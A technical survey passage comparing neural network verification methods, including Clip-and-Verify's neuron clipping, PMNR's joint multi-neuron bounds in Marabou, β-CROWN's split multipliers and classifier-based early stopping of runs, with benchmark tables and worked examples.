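Complete clipping gave the fewest subproblems on every benchmark but was fastest only on LSNC. On NN4Sys, it took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping alone removed nearly half of the subproblems there, and complete clipping's extra work on individual neurons removed few more.

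The number of verified instances rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two. Almost all the time saved on ACAS Xu came from two hard instances. The 281 seconds appear to include the 120-second time limit for one of them, which α,β-CROWN didn't solve and relaxed clipping solved in under 8 seconds. The other 137 instances took about a second each with or without clipping.

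Tightening individual neurons made a bigger difference on harder control problems. In the *Clip-and-Verify* slides, the cartpole task took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. On the largest quadrotor task, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours.

The team also added clipping to β-CROWN, which splits on neurons, and tightened only selected neurons. The averages below cover verified instances only:

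| Benchmark | Verified | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 → 22 | 30,950 → 20,191 | 29.4 → 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 → 126 | 1,536 → 153 | 8.2 → 6.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 → 140 | 831 → 188 | 8.7 → 9.5 |

On CIFAR-100, clipping cut the number of subproblems by 90% but the average time by only 19%, because each remaining subproblem took about eight times as long. The newly verified instances are probably harder than the rest and may raise the averages, which could explain the longer time on TinyImageNet.

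### Scoring the neurons

Complete clipping needs memory proportional to the number of subproblems, the number of neurons in the widest layer and the number of conditions. On large networks, Clip-and-Verify therefore ranks the unstable neurons in each layer and applies complete clipping only to the top few. The smaller input box still helps tighten the bounds on the other neurons.

The ranking uses a score from BaBSR, which was designed for choosing splits:

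score = |l|u/(u + |l|) × max(0, −A)

The first factor is the largest output that the triangle allows at input 0, which is listed in the last column of the earlier table. A is the neuron's average coefficient in the linear lower bound on the network's output. If A is negative, a tighter interval helps by lowering the upper edge of the triangle. If A is positive, the interval affects the bound only through the choice of slope, so the score is zero.

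In the three-neuron example, the first two neurons score zero. The third, which has a coefficient of −1, scores 0.67 with the interval [−1, 2] and 0.375 with [−0.5, 1.5]. The difference predicts a gain of about 0.29 from tightening the interval, and the LP value rises by 0.25.

Simpler rules use the width of the interval, u − l, or the product |l|u, which is twice the triangle's area. These invented neurons show how the rules can disagree:

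| Neuron | Interval | A | Width | Product | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | [−0.1, 10] | −1 | 10.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | [−3, 3] | −0.1 | 6 | 9 | 0.15 |

All three neurons are unstable, so instability alone can't rank them. Ranking them by width puts neuron 2 first, although it is nearly stable and its triangle is thin. Ranking by the product puts neuron 3 first, although it hardly affects the output, and ranking by estimated effect puts neuron 1 first.

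None of these rules measures how much tighter an interval could become. A neuron may have a high score because its input actually varies widely, in which case clipping can't narrow the interval. The score suits splitting better because a split removes the triangle relaxation even when the interval can't be narrowed.

### What the selection experiments found

*Clip-and-Verify* compared these rules with random choice on two image benchmarks, tightening 10 or 20 neurons per layer. The table gives the average number of subproblems and the average time per instance:

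| Rule | TinyImageNet, 10 | TinyImageNet, 20 | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 485; 16.3 s | 381; 18.1 s | 907; 26.2 s | 712; 29.1 s |
| Product | 453; 16.5 s | 370; 17.9 s | 847; 26.6 s | 692; 28.8 s |
| Width | 420; 16.8 s | 365; 17.2 s | 785; 27.0 s | 682; 27.7 s |
| Estimated effect | 388; 16.2 s | 342; 15.1 s | 726; 26.1 s | 640; 24.3 s |

Choosing neurons by estimated effect led to the fewest subproblems in every column. With 20 neurons per layer, it also took about 17% less time than random choice. With 10, it needed 20% fewer subproblems than random choice but saved only 0.1 seconds.

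The width rule always produced the second-fewest subproblems, fewer than the product rule. But with 10 neurons per layer, it was the slowest rule on both benchmarks, slower even than random choice.

The experiment has no reported repeat runs, but the times for tightening every neuron give a rough measure of noise. The choice of rule could not matter in that case, yet the four average times on TinyImageNet ranged from 22.3 to 22.7 seconds. Differences of a few tenths of a second are therefore weak evidence for any rule. The advantage of the estimated effect at 20 neurons is much larger than that, at least on these two benchmarks.

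The best number of neurons to tighten also depended on the selection rule. Tightening 20 per layer instead of 10 made the search slower when neurons were chosen at random, by width or by product, and faster only when they were chosen by estimated effect.

A separate test varied the number of neurons on a smaller CIFAR-10 network:

| Neurons per layer | Verified | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
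| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Tightening the first 20 neurons per layer removed 27% of the subproblems and helped verify two more images in almost the same average time. Tightening the next 30 removed only another 2% and added 14% to the time. Tightening every neuron removed far more subproblems but took nearly twice as long as tightening 20 per layer, and one image reached the time limit. The paper's text reports time savings of up to 19% from selecting neurons, but its table shows no saving.

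On LSNC, by contrast, the total time fell steadily as the verifier tightened more neurons, from 13.4 seconds with none to 9.7 with half of them and 7.7 with all. With five sixths of the neurons tightened, each subproblem took nearly seven times as long as with none, but there were only a tenth as many subproblems. Any rule that left some neurons out would have slowed the search down.

PMNR, the method in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), also selects neurons with a heuristic, but bounds them jointly.

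## PMNR: one round of tightening compared with ten

Partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR), which Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz describe in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, picks two or three neurons and limits the values they can take together. This can raise the bound above the LP value. PMNR works in rounds, and Shmuel and Katz compared budgets of one and ten rounds.

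### What a joint bound adds

Call the outputs in the three-neuron example y₁, y₂ and y₃. With b = 0.7, the LP value is −0.05, because the relaxation allows y₁ = 0 and y₃ = 0.75 together. In the real network, the outputs always satisfy

y₃ − y₁ ≤ 0.5

We can prove this by checking each combination of on/off states for the first and third neurons. If both are on, the difference is (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. If only the third is on, x is at most 0, so the difference, x + 0.5, is at most 0.5. If both are off, the difference is 0. The first neuron can't be on while the third is off.

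With this inequality added, the linear program gives

margin = y₁ + y₂ − y₃ + 0.7 ≥ y₂ + 0.2 ≥ 0.2

which is the exact value. One joint bound has verified the instance without splitting the problem.

### One round, step by step

A round of PMNR has four steps:

1. DeepPoly computes an interval and a pair of bounding lines for every neuron.
2. PMNR scores the unstable neurons, finds the layer with the highest total score, and selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
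3. It derives joint bounds on the selected neurons.
4. It solves linear programs that include the joint bounds, to tighten the intervals throughout the network.

The score comes from a rule for choosing which neurons to split. For each state of a neuron, PMNR bounds the network's output from above and below, then combines the results and takes the average width of the range. Shmuel and Katz reason that if a neuron is worth splitting, the ordinary relaxation handles it badly, so it should also be worth including in a joint bound.

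For two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, the joint bounds have the form

ε₁(y₁ − a₁z₁) + ε₂(y₂ − a₂z₂) ≤ t

where a₁ and a₂ are the slopes of the neurons' lower lines or of their upper lines, and each ε is 1 or −1. The bound in the example has both slopes at 0, ε = −1 for the first neuron and ε = 1 for the third. Two neurons allow four sign patterns. With three neurons, where one ε may also be 0, there are 20, and with four there would be 72, so Shmuel and Katz never select more than three.

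The remaining task is to find a small t that is still valid. PMNR does this with a generalized form of INVPROP, a dual method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023). Like the earlier duals, PMNR improves t by gradient steps and can stop at any point. It then repeats the optimization for each combination of on/off states and keeps the loosest result, as in the example. For two ReLUs, this takes five optimizations per joint bound.

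The linear programs take more work. PMNR uses a forward pass, which includes constraints from the current and earlier layers, and a backward pass, which includes those from the current and later layers. If each pass minimizes and maximizes the input of every hidden neuron, a network with 800 of them needs 3,200 linear programs per round.

### Why a second round can help

In ordinary bound propagation, a layer's intervals depend only on earlier layers, so repeating the pass with the same slopes changes nothing. PMNR's backward pass also assumes the property is false and computes the neuron values this would require. A tighter interval in a late layer can then tighten one in an early layer, which may tighten the late one again. New intervals also change the scores, so the next round may select other neurons.

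Repeated tightening can be very effective. Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to enclose all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. On one control problem, repetition shrank the intermediate intervals by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the enclosure by four orders of magnitude. But their method starts with almost no restriction on the input, so the first intervals are very loose. A robustness query starts from a small region around one image, so repetition probably helps less there.

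PMNR stops when it has completed n rounds, when step 4 changes no interval, or when the constraints contradict each other. A contradiction proves the property. Under the second condition, even a tiny improvement that makes no neuron stable is enough to start another round. The linear-programming passes come from the verifier in *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022), which instead stops when a round makes no further neuron stable, usually within six rounds. Shmuel and Katz don't report how many of the ten rounds their queries used.

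### The main test

Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with a search over neuron states. By default, Marabou runs DeepPoly at every state of the search (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Shmuel and Katz replaced only the first run with PMNR, because repeating PMNR would take too long. Each query therefore goes through PMNR's rounds only once, however many subproblems follow, whereas α-CROWN and BaDNB set a budget for each subproblem.

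The test had 344 robustness queries on six classifiers of handwritten digits, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (just under four hours) per query on a dual-core machine. A query counts as solved if Marabou either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so the counts include more than verified instances. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. PMNR had a budget of ten rounds. Each cell gives the number of solved queries and their average time:

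| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | PMNR, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) | 100 (68 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 | 98 (305 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 | 29 (1,147 s) |
| ReLU, sign, max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 | 9 (34 s) |
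| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) | 10 (69 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) | 27 (21 s) |
| Total | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) | 273 (261 s) |

The paper's text reports that DeepPoly solved 156 queries on the first four networks, but the entries in its table add up to 174, which is also consistent with the overall total of 202.

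PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on the 8×100 network. Deriving joint bounds for nearly all neurons took so long that Marabou solved no queries on three networks. On the network with bilinear and softmax layers, Marabou solved all 36 queries with these bounds, compared with 29 for PMNR, but took about 120 times as long per solved query.

Choosing neurons at random did as well as choosing them by score on four of the six networks, and the whole difference of 28 queries came from the other two. On the network with sign and max layers, PMNR with random neurons solved half as many queries as plain DeepPoly.

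Shmuel and Katz also ran the linear-programming passes without joint bounds. Marabou then solved 194 queries, eight fewer than with DeepPoly, so the passes alone don't explain PMNR's advantage.

### One round against ten

The budget test used the same 344 queries:

| Network | One round | Ten rounds | Change in total time over solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 (49 s) | 100 (67 s) | +1,800 s |
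| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 97 (234 s) | 98 (294 s) | +6,100 s |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 27 (137 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | +34,600 s |
| ReLU, sign, max | 18 (5,607 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | +9,600 s |
| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 29 (57 s) | 29 (54 s) | −90 s |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid | 27 (28 s) | 27 (22 s) | −160 s |
| Total | 298 (451 s) | 301 (619 s) | +51,800 s |

DeepPoly left 142 queries unsolved. One round of PMNR reduced that number to 46, and nine more rounds reduced it to 43. Two of the three additional queries solved were on the 14×28 network and one was on the 8×100 network.

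Two thirds of the added time was spent on the 14×28 network. The two extra queries took at most 28,200 of the 34,600 seconds added on that network, because each had to finish within the time limit. If Marabou solved the same 27 queries as before, they took at least 6,400 seconds longer in total, and their average time rose from 137 seconds to at least 374.

The 5×100 network gives the clearest measure of the overhead, because Marabou solved all 100 queries with either budget. The larger budget raised the average time by 18 seconds, or 37%.

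### Two prices for an extra query

Ten rounds solved three more queries than one round and took about 52,000 seconds longer, counting only the time spent on solved queries. That is about 17,300 seconds per extra query, longer than the time limit for a single query.

This figure leaves out the time Marabou spent on queries it failed to solve, including the three extra queries when it used one round. If every unsolved query ran for the full 14,100 seconds, one round would have taken about 783,000 seconds in total and ten rounds about 793,000. The difference is about 1%, or roughly 3,200 seconds per extra query. On the 8×100 network, ten rounds would have reduced the total by 12%, because the extra query they solved no longer ran to the limit.

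The assumption may not hold for every query, because the machines had only 4 GB of memory and a run that exhausted it would have ended early. The paper doesn't report how long the unsolved queries ran.

An average over solved queries can make a weaker method look faster. PMNR averaged 261 seconds with random neurons and 619 seconds with scored neurons, largely because random selection failed on the slow queries. On the network with sign and max layers, random selection solved nine queries in an average of 34 seconds, while scored selection solved 18 in an average of 6,138 seconds.

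Some solver comparisons charge even more than the time limit for a failure. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page sets out the rules of a contest for logic solvers, which ranks them by a score called PAR-2 that charges twice the limit for each unsolved problem. By that measure, ten rounds come out ahead:

| Charge per unsolved query | One round | Ten rounds | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
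| Nothing | 135,000 s | 186,000 s | One round |
| 14,100 s (the limit) | 783,000 s | 793,000 s | One round, by 1% |
| 28,200 s (twice the limit) | 1,432,000 s | 1,399,000 s | Ten rounds, by 2% |

The totals are equal when about 17,300 seconds are added for each unsolved query. This matches the extra time per additional answer calculated from solved queries alone, so that figure is the least computing time an answer must be worth to justify ten rounds. If an engineer would otherwise spend six hours of computing time on each unsolved query with another method, ten rounds are the better choice. If an unsolved query takes no time beyond what was already spent on it, one round is slightly better.

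*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) checks whether its ranking of methods depends on how timeouts are counted, by counting each timeout as one, two and ten times the time limit. Its ranking stayed the same, but the ranking of the two PMNR budgets changes when each timeout counts as twice the limit instead of once.

### What three queries can show

A difference of three queries is too small to establish that ten rounds solve more than one. The evidence is strongest if ten rounds solved every query that one round did, plus three more. Even then, if the number of rounds made no difference and each of those three queries was equally likely to be solved by either setting alone, the same setting would solve all three a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker if ten rounds also failed on some queries that one round solved.

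Chance affects Marabou's results. According to Wu and colleagues, its default search procedure makes random choices, and Marabou can take advantage of this by running the same query several times in parallel with different random seeds. Shmuel and Katz report one count for each budget and no repeated runs. The two extra queries on the 14×28 network are also closely related, since all 36 queries on that network concern the same image.

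The test shows that most of PMNR's benefit comes in the first round. That round added 96 solved queries and the next nine added 3, a difference too large to be explained by random variation of a few queries. But the test had no settings between one and ten rounds, so it can't identify the best budget. Two rounds might have solved the same 301 queries as ten in much less time.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* offers some independent evidence that later rounds have a small, real effect. It compared one round of linear-programming passes with repeated rounds that continued until a stopping rule applied. Neither version used joint bounds or a search afterwards. On two sets of 100 queries, which Shmuel and Katz later reused for their 5×100 and 8×100 networks, the number of verified queries rose from 52 to 56 and from 43 to 46. Later rounds can't loosen the intervals, so without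 a search, chance is unlikely to explain the gains. The repeated rounds took about 16 and 25 more seconds per additional verified query.

When an exact solver took over the undecided queries, each additional solved query took much more time. On 298 queries about a job scheduler, with a one-hour limit per query, repeated rounds solved 275 and a single round solved 270. Counting only time spent on solved queries, each additional one took about 6,800 seconds, or 1.9 times the limit. Repeated rounds solved more queries than a single round only when the time limit exceeded about 1,000 seconds. When the 23 queries still unsolved were given two hours each, a single round solved one and repeated rounds solved four.

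## Ending a whole verification run early

Whether ten rounds of PMNR were better than one depended on how much time was counted for an unsolved query. Ending a search before its time limit reduces that time. In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues stopped branch and bound after a few minutes and kept the bound it had reached. Konstantin Kaulen, Matthias König and Holger Hoos instead trained classifiers to predict during a run whether it would time out.

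### Multipliers for splits

When a split fixes a neuron as off, its input z is at most zero everywhere in that subproblem. β-CROWN enforces this condition by adding βz to the linear lower bound, whereas α-CROWN ignores it. If the neuron is on, β-CROWN subtracts βz instead. By weak duality, every multiplier β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. The optimizer adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes.

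In the three-neuron example with b = 0.7, fixing the third neuron as off means that x + 0.5 ≤ 0. The linear function becomes

(a₁ − a₂)x + 0.7 + β(x + 0.5)

The best bound without the last term is 0.7, because x still ranges from −1 to 1. Setting a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 and β = 1 cancels the x terms and gives a bound of 1.2, the exact minimum for that subproblem.

The multipliers can also reveal that a subproblem is empty. If the first neuron is on and the third is off, x must be at least 0 and at most −0.5, which is impossible. Giving both splits the same multiplier t adds −tx + t(x + 0.5) = 0.5t to the bound, which grows without limit as t increases. The bound eventually becomes positive, so the verifier discards the subproblem without the linear-programming solver that Xu and colleagues needed. If the optimizer stops too soon, the empty subproblem stays open and wastes time, but the proof remains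 sound.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the optimal value of the LP that includes the split conditions. In their experiments, they took 20 Adam steps per bound. They optimized the intermediate bounds once, on the original problem, and afterwards updated only those of the split neurons.

### The bound from an unfinished search

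Every input belongs to at least one subproblem, so the smallest of the subproblems' bounds holds for the whole input region, as it did for the two pieces of the three-neuron example. Closed subproblems have positive bounds and open ones don't, so while any subproblem is open, the smallest bound belongs to an open one.

Suppose a search stops with two closed subproblems, with lower bounds of 0.3 and 0.1, and two open ones, with lower bounds of −0.05 and −0.2. The bound for the original problem is the lowest of the four, −0.2. It proves that the wrong class can't lead by more than 0.2, but it doesn't verify the instance. Improving the −0.05 bound would not change this result.

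Even without a time limit, the search can end undecided if the list of open subproblems reaches its memory limit or if the lower and upper bounds are close enough.

On the OVAL dataset, with a limit of one hour per property, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds on the Base network and left three of the 100 properties undecided. Those three took 10,800 of the 11,823 total seconds, or 91%, while the other 97 averaged about 10.5 seconds. On the Wide network, two undecided properties took 92% of the time. More than 90% of the properties on each network took less than ten seconds, so a ten-second limit on Base would have cut the total to at most 1,000 seconds and lost no more than six of the 97 answers.

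### Stopped searches against tighter relaxations

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with verifiers that compute one bound per property and don't split. The first comparison used 1,000 images per network and covers some of the networks from the OptC2V experiment. PRIMA, like PMNR, bounds several neurons jointly. Each cell gives the share of images verified and the average time per image:

| Network | CROWN | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack limit |
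|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 16.0% (0.7 s) | 42.9% (137 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST 9×200 | 25.9% (5.6 s) | 52.8% (3,451 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% (3 s) | 43.6% (55 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% (21 s) | 77.1% (102 s) | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3.1 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 35.9% (4 s) | 39.8% (105 s) | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (6.8 s) | 48.1% |

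β-CROWN verified the most images on all five networks, and on MNIST ConvSmall it came within half a percentage point of the attack limit. The times are harder to compare, because CROWN and OptC2V ran on CPUs. On the two fully connected networks, β-CROWN also had help from a mixed-integer solver, which tightened some intermediate bounds and took 80% of the time budget.

The second comparison used seven networks trained on adversarial examples, with 200 images each. It included SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that runs on a GPU. The SDP-FO results come from its own paper, since repeating them would have taken too long. The table covers four of the networks. The LP uses the intermediate bounds that α-CROWN optimized:

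| Network | α-CROWN | LP | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 14.0% (40 s) | 43.4% (>20 h) | 44.5% (136 s) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% (5.5 s) | 21.5% (977 s) | 32.8% (>25 h) | 38.0% (344 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 36.0% (2.0 s) | 36.0% (122 s) | 39.6% (>25 h) | 41.5% (4.8 s) | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 50.0% |
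| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 25.0% (2.3 s) | 25.0% (95 s) | 39.6% (>25 h) | 37.5% (34 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |

The LP verified the same percentage of images as α-CROWN on all seven networks but took 15 to 360 times as long. Closing any optimization gap left by α-CROWN therefore did not raise the number of verified images. Splitting raised the percentage verified by 56.5 points on MNIST CNN-A-Adv and by 4 to 25 points on the other six networks.

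Two other branch-and-bound verifiers had a three-minute limit in this test. On MNIST CNN-A-Adv, the Active Set verifier reached 63.0% and the method of Xu and colleagues reached 66.0%, so most of the advantage over PRIMA doesn't depend on the split multipliers. For the method of Xu and colleagues, the test used β-CROWN's code with the multipliers switched off. Switching them on increased the share of images verified by between 0 and 8.5 percentage points and reduced the average time on six of the seven networks.

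In a separate test of the bounds themselves, β-CROWN with three minutes per bound gave tighter bounds than SDP-FO did in an average of 178 minutes, for all 100 images on each of two networks. SDP-FO's bounds were still very loose after three minutes.

Splitting helped much less, however, for the ℓ₂ regions in the SDP-CROWN experiments. On a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B, Chiu and colleagues found that β-CROWN verified 3% of images in an average of 193 seconds, while SDP-CROWN verified 49.5% in 16 seconds. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), adds constraints derived during the search, but it did no better than β-CROWN on that network.

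### Predicting a timeout

A time limit is the same for every instance, but Kaulen and colleagues wanted to stop only the runs that would fail anyway. They allowed 600 seconds per instance and, every ten seconds, used a classifier to estimate whether the verifier would still be undecided at that limit.

Some of the classifier's inputs, or features, stay fixed during the run:

- the gap between the two highest class scores on the unaltered image
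- the bounds before branch and bound starts
- the smallest margin that an attack found
- the number of unstable neurons

Other features change as the search proceeds, including the number of subproblems, the share already verified, the depth of the search, the current bound for the whole problem and the time taken by the latest GPU batch. For α,β-CROWN, the number of subproblems and the current bound were among the most useful features. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, probably because no run came close to splitting them all.

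Each classifier is a random forest of 200 decision trees that vote on whether the run will time out. The run stops when the estimated probability of a timeout exceeds a threshold, set to 0.99 in the main test. In effect, at least 199 trees must predict a timeout. The risk of losing a solvable instance can still exceed 1%, because an instance that needs 300 seconds has to pass about 30 checks and a single false alarm ends the run.

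On average, the classifiers caught 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances that were still running after ten seconds. Predicting the running time itself worked less well, and Kaulen and colleagues did not consider those predictions reliable enough to use.

### Time saved and instances lost

The test covered α,β-CROWN, OVAL and VeriNet, a verifier that combines bound propagation with a linear-programming solver. As in the PMNR test, solved instances include those with a counterexample. Each cell shows the share of the original running time that remained and the change in the number of solved instances. A dash means that the verifier didn't support the network:

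| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | OVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 70%; 0 | 28%; −4 | 9%; 0 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 43%; −1 | 22%; −1 | 4%; −1 |
| MNIST Conv Big | 68%; 0 | 49%; 0 | 41%; −1 |
| MNIST Conv Small | 80%; −10 | 94%; 0 | 100%; 0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet 2B | 28%; 0 | 46%; 0 | — |
| Marabou | 5%; −1 | 12%; −8 | 9%; −2 |
| Oval21 | 15%; −3 | 26%; −3 | 19%; −2 |
| ViT | 5%; 0 | — | — |
| SRI ResNet A | 7%; −1 | 14%; 0 | — |
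| CIFAR-100 | 20%; −1 | 49%; 0 | — |
| TinyImageNet | 31%; 0 | 66%; −2 | — |

The average saving over these 27 results is 64%. Total GPU hours fell by more, 77% (from 1,072 to 242), because benchmarks with many timeouts take the most time and also gave the largest savings. Ending runs early lost 41 of 13,348 solved instances, or 0.3%.

A quarter of the losses came from α,β-CROWN on Conv Small. The verifier had originally solved 979 of 980 instances there, so a perfect predictor could have saved at most ten minutes. The classifier had almost no timeouts to learn from, and it stopped the runs on ten solvable instances early, saving about 16 minutes.

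The savings don't include the time spent collecting training data. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each verifier and benchmark, using four fifths of the instances, and simulated the early stops on recorded runs. Someone with 500 new instances would first have to run 400 of them to the end. On the Marabou benchmark, a set of CIFAR-10 instances named after the verifier, α,β-CROWN would then save about 19% of the total time instead of 95%. The method is therefore most useful when many more queries on the same network will follow.

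Unlike prediction, a shorter time limit needs no training. On the Marabou benchmark, a ten-second limit would have taken at most 1.4 hours and lost between 11 and 15 instances, while prediction took 2.5 hours with α,β-CROWN and lost one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a short limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per query with α,β-CROWN, and between 1% and 5% of instances timed out in its main results.

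Such limits don't suit every kind of verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers that analyse a network's program code. Their correct verdicts were spread fairly evenly over the 900 seconds allowed, so a much shorter limit would have lost a large share of them.

### What "unknown" leaves out

When β-CROWN stops at its time limit, the bound it has computed is proven, even if it is negative. A predicted timeout is only a guess about the rest of the run, and a method that stops because of it returns "unknown". Neither way of stopping can lead to a false proof, but a wrong prediction can end a run that would have solved the instance a minute later.

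The two methods can be combined. α,β-CROWN already tracks the smallest bound over its open subproblems, and the classifier uses this bound as a feature. The verifier could report the bound whenever it abandons a run, without extra computation.

### When the saved time verifies more instances

Suppose someone has ten GPU hours for the 500 instances of the Marabou benchmark. With the standard procedure, α,β-CROWN takes 372 seconds per instance on average, most of it spent on timeouts, so it would get through about 97 instances and solve about 37. With early stops and already trained classifiers, it would get through all 500 in 2.5 hours and solve 192.

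With a budget of 52 hours, the standard procedure also finishes, and it solves 193 instances. Stopping early still solves 192 and leaves about 49 hours unused. Dividing that time equally would give each of the 308 undecided instances 9.6 minutes, roughly what stopping early saved on each, so resuming all of them would mostly repeat the standard procedure. To solve more instances than the standard procedure, the verifier has to use the saved time to solve at least two more, for example by spending two hours on each of 24 undecided instances or by trying a tighter relaxation.

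In general, stopping early increases the number of solved instances if

S/c > L

where S is the time saved, L is the number of solvable instances given up, and c is the time needed to solve one more instance elsewhere. Lowering the threshold raises both S and L. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks, with the last column comparing each row with the one above it:

| Threshold | GPU hours | Solved | Hours saved per instance given up |
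|---|---|---|---|
| No early stops | 325.8 | 5,785 | — |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 5,744 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 5,625 | 0.1 |

If many instances remain untried, even a threshold of 0.5 is worthwhile, because lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 saved about seven minutes for each instance lost, while α,β-CROWN at 0.99 solved one instance for every 45 seconds of running time. If only hard instances remain and each takes two hours to solve, a threshold of 0.99 is worthwhile but lowering it to 0.9 isn't.

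The value of c also depends on what the verifier does with the saved time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) estimates a difficulty profile for each instance, which can help show whether an instance that times out needs a tighter relaxation or better splits. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused information from earlier solutions after changing the input, the size of the region or the network. The solver could then verify some instances that it couldn't finish from scratch within the time limit, so an instance correctly predicted to time out may still be solvable from a better starting point.
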